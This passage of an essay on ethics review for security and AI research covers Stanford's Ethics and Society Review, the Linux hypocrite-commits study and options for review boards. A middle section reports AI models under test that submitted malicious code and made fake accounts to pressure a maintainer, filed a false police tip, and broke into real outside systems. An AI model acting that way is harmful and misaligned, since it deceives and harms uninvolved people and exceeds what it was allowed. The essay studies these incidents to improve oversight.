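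But all these reviews come after the experiment. A conference can refuse to reward researchers who wasted a maintainer's time, which may discourage other researchers, but the maintainer has already lost that time. Hantke and colleagues discuss a proposal for "federated review boards", which would review security studies early, as institutional review boards do, but with the conferences' expertise.

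### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford University found another way to review research early. Its Ethics and Society Review considers risks to society, which the university's ethics board doesn't, and researchers can't get certain grants until they have completed it. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it works:

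1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant application. It describes the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and what they will do about them.
2. The funding programme chooses the proposals it likes on their merits.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each of these proposals and rate how concerned they are.
4. The panel either clears the project or asks the researchers to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once.
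5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the programme, which has the final say, releases the money.

In one case, researchers wanted to develop AI to interpret remote sensing data for environmental work. They acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use it for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panel answered that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, and that the researchers were only assuming other data would be more attractive. An ordinary ethics board would have had no reason to discuss this, since the project had no participants.

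The review handled 41 proposals in its first year:

| | Large grants | Seed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 6 | 35 |
| Asked to respond to concerns | 6 | 10 |
| Eventually supported by the panel | 6 | 35 |

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and the published version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77% for the 58% figure. Bernstein and colleagues also note that a few people had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

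These results show that researchers will tolerate such a review and that many think it affects their work, but not that it prevents harm, which would be much harder to measure. The panel rejected nothing, partly because it aims to improve projects and treats rejection as a last resort. The review has continued, and undated instructions from Stanford put the total at more than 70 proposals.

A funding condition works best for expensive projects. The Linux experiment needed little more than a few emails, so researchers could have run it without applying for a new grant. The Stanford panel also leaves risks to research participants to the ethics board. Both could have overlooked the risks to Linux's maintainers if the board decided that the maintainers weren't subjects and the panel assumed that the board was protecting them.

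### AI tests that reached strangers

AI research has a similar gap. NeurIPS asks authors, in a checklist, about ethics board approval for research with human subjects, and they can answer that the question doesn't apply. That answer may be accurate for a study of what an AI agent can do on a computer, because nobody enrolled. But agents with internet access can still contact people, as several did in 2026.

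In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute says no harm resulted.

The same month, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic called the overall impact of this and similar incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The tip was marked as spam, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

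Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

The British test closely resembles the Minnesota experiment. Both involved bad code, false identities and a maintainer who hadn't agreed to any of it. The main difference is that Wu and Lu chose to deceive people, whereas in the British case the model did so while others were testing it, though this may not matter much to the maintainer.

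It isn't clear that any ethics review covered these people. None of the organisations seems to have said that a board reviewed the tests beforehand, and the Common Rule probably didn't require a review, since a company and a British government body ran the tests. Even a federally funded lab could have argued, as Minnesota's researchers did, that it was studying a system rather than people.

Even a board that reviewed such a test might have approved it, because a plan that describes a closed simulation includes no strangers for the board to protect. The Menlo approach is more useful here because it includes planning for accidents. A reviewer could ask who would be affected if the simulation turned out to be connected to the internet, and how quickly anyone would notice. The second question matters especially in the Philadelphia case, where a list of people to notify would have been no help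 until somebody discovered the tip.

### Should ethics boards do this work?

The best argument for extending ethics boards is that they can already stop a study before it begins. Scott Desposato, a political scientist who studies these boards, told Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) that researchers, including computer scientists, should seek permission whenever possible. The Menlo Report argued that computer research would benefit from ethics board oversight.

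Michael Oakes disagreed. He had led ethics boards for 20 years and was about to become Minnesota's interim head of research. He accepted that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission, but thought it misguided to put computer science experiments through a process designed for human subjects. He wanted university departments to oversee them instead. His view has some support even from people who want stricter review. The Menlo Report warns that boards with little technical expertise may wrongly exempt risky studies, and Bernstein and colleagues worry that complicated regulations encourage people to comply on paper without behaving more ethically. IEEE S&P points out that researchers in some countries have no board to ask.

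Review by a department also has a weakness, since the reviewers may share the researchers' assumptions. Nobody in Wu and Lu's group thought that emailing maintainers was research on people, and their colleagues might not have thought so either.

It would make sense to divide reviews by the kind of harm. An ethics board knows how to judge deception, consent and debriefing, so it could review any study that contacts people or might plausibly do so by accident. A university could adopt this as its own policy without waiting for the Common Rule to change. A separate panel like Stanford's is better suited to judging later misuse, because that takes people who understand the technology and its likely users.

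Neither would automatically cover companies, which run many of the riskiest tests and don't depend on university grants. Companies can set up reviews voluntarily. Bernstein and colleagues praise Microsoft's ethics review programme, established in 2013, for considering effects on communities and societies. But Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M three years later, and it isn't clear whether the programme reviewed it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies tie review to something researchers need, such as permission to hire. For tests of AI agents, it would be a good choice to tie review to internet access, because a test without it is much less likely to reach a stranger.

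### Could review slow down protective work?

The Menlo Report warns that trying to avoid all risk can have "a chilling effect on beneficial research". There don't seem to be good figures on how often ethics review delays AI safety work, but it easily could. Ethics boards often have monthly deadlines, whereas Tianshi Li warned Anthropic about its interviews with scientists the day after their release. If Li had waited for a board, more people could have downloaded the interviews.

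Fast review would help most in cases like this, where the data is already public and the researcher contacts only the company responsible. A reviewer might still have asked Li to keep the names secret, which she did anyway. A short form and an answer within a day or two would probably have been enough.

The argument about delay is much weaker for the Linux experiment. According to Wu and Lu, the maintainers already knew about the weakness being studied. Spending a month asking Linux's leaders for permission would have done the public very little harm and might have prevented the paper's withdrawal.
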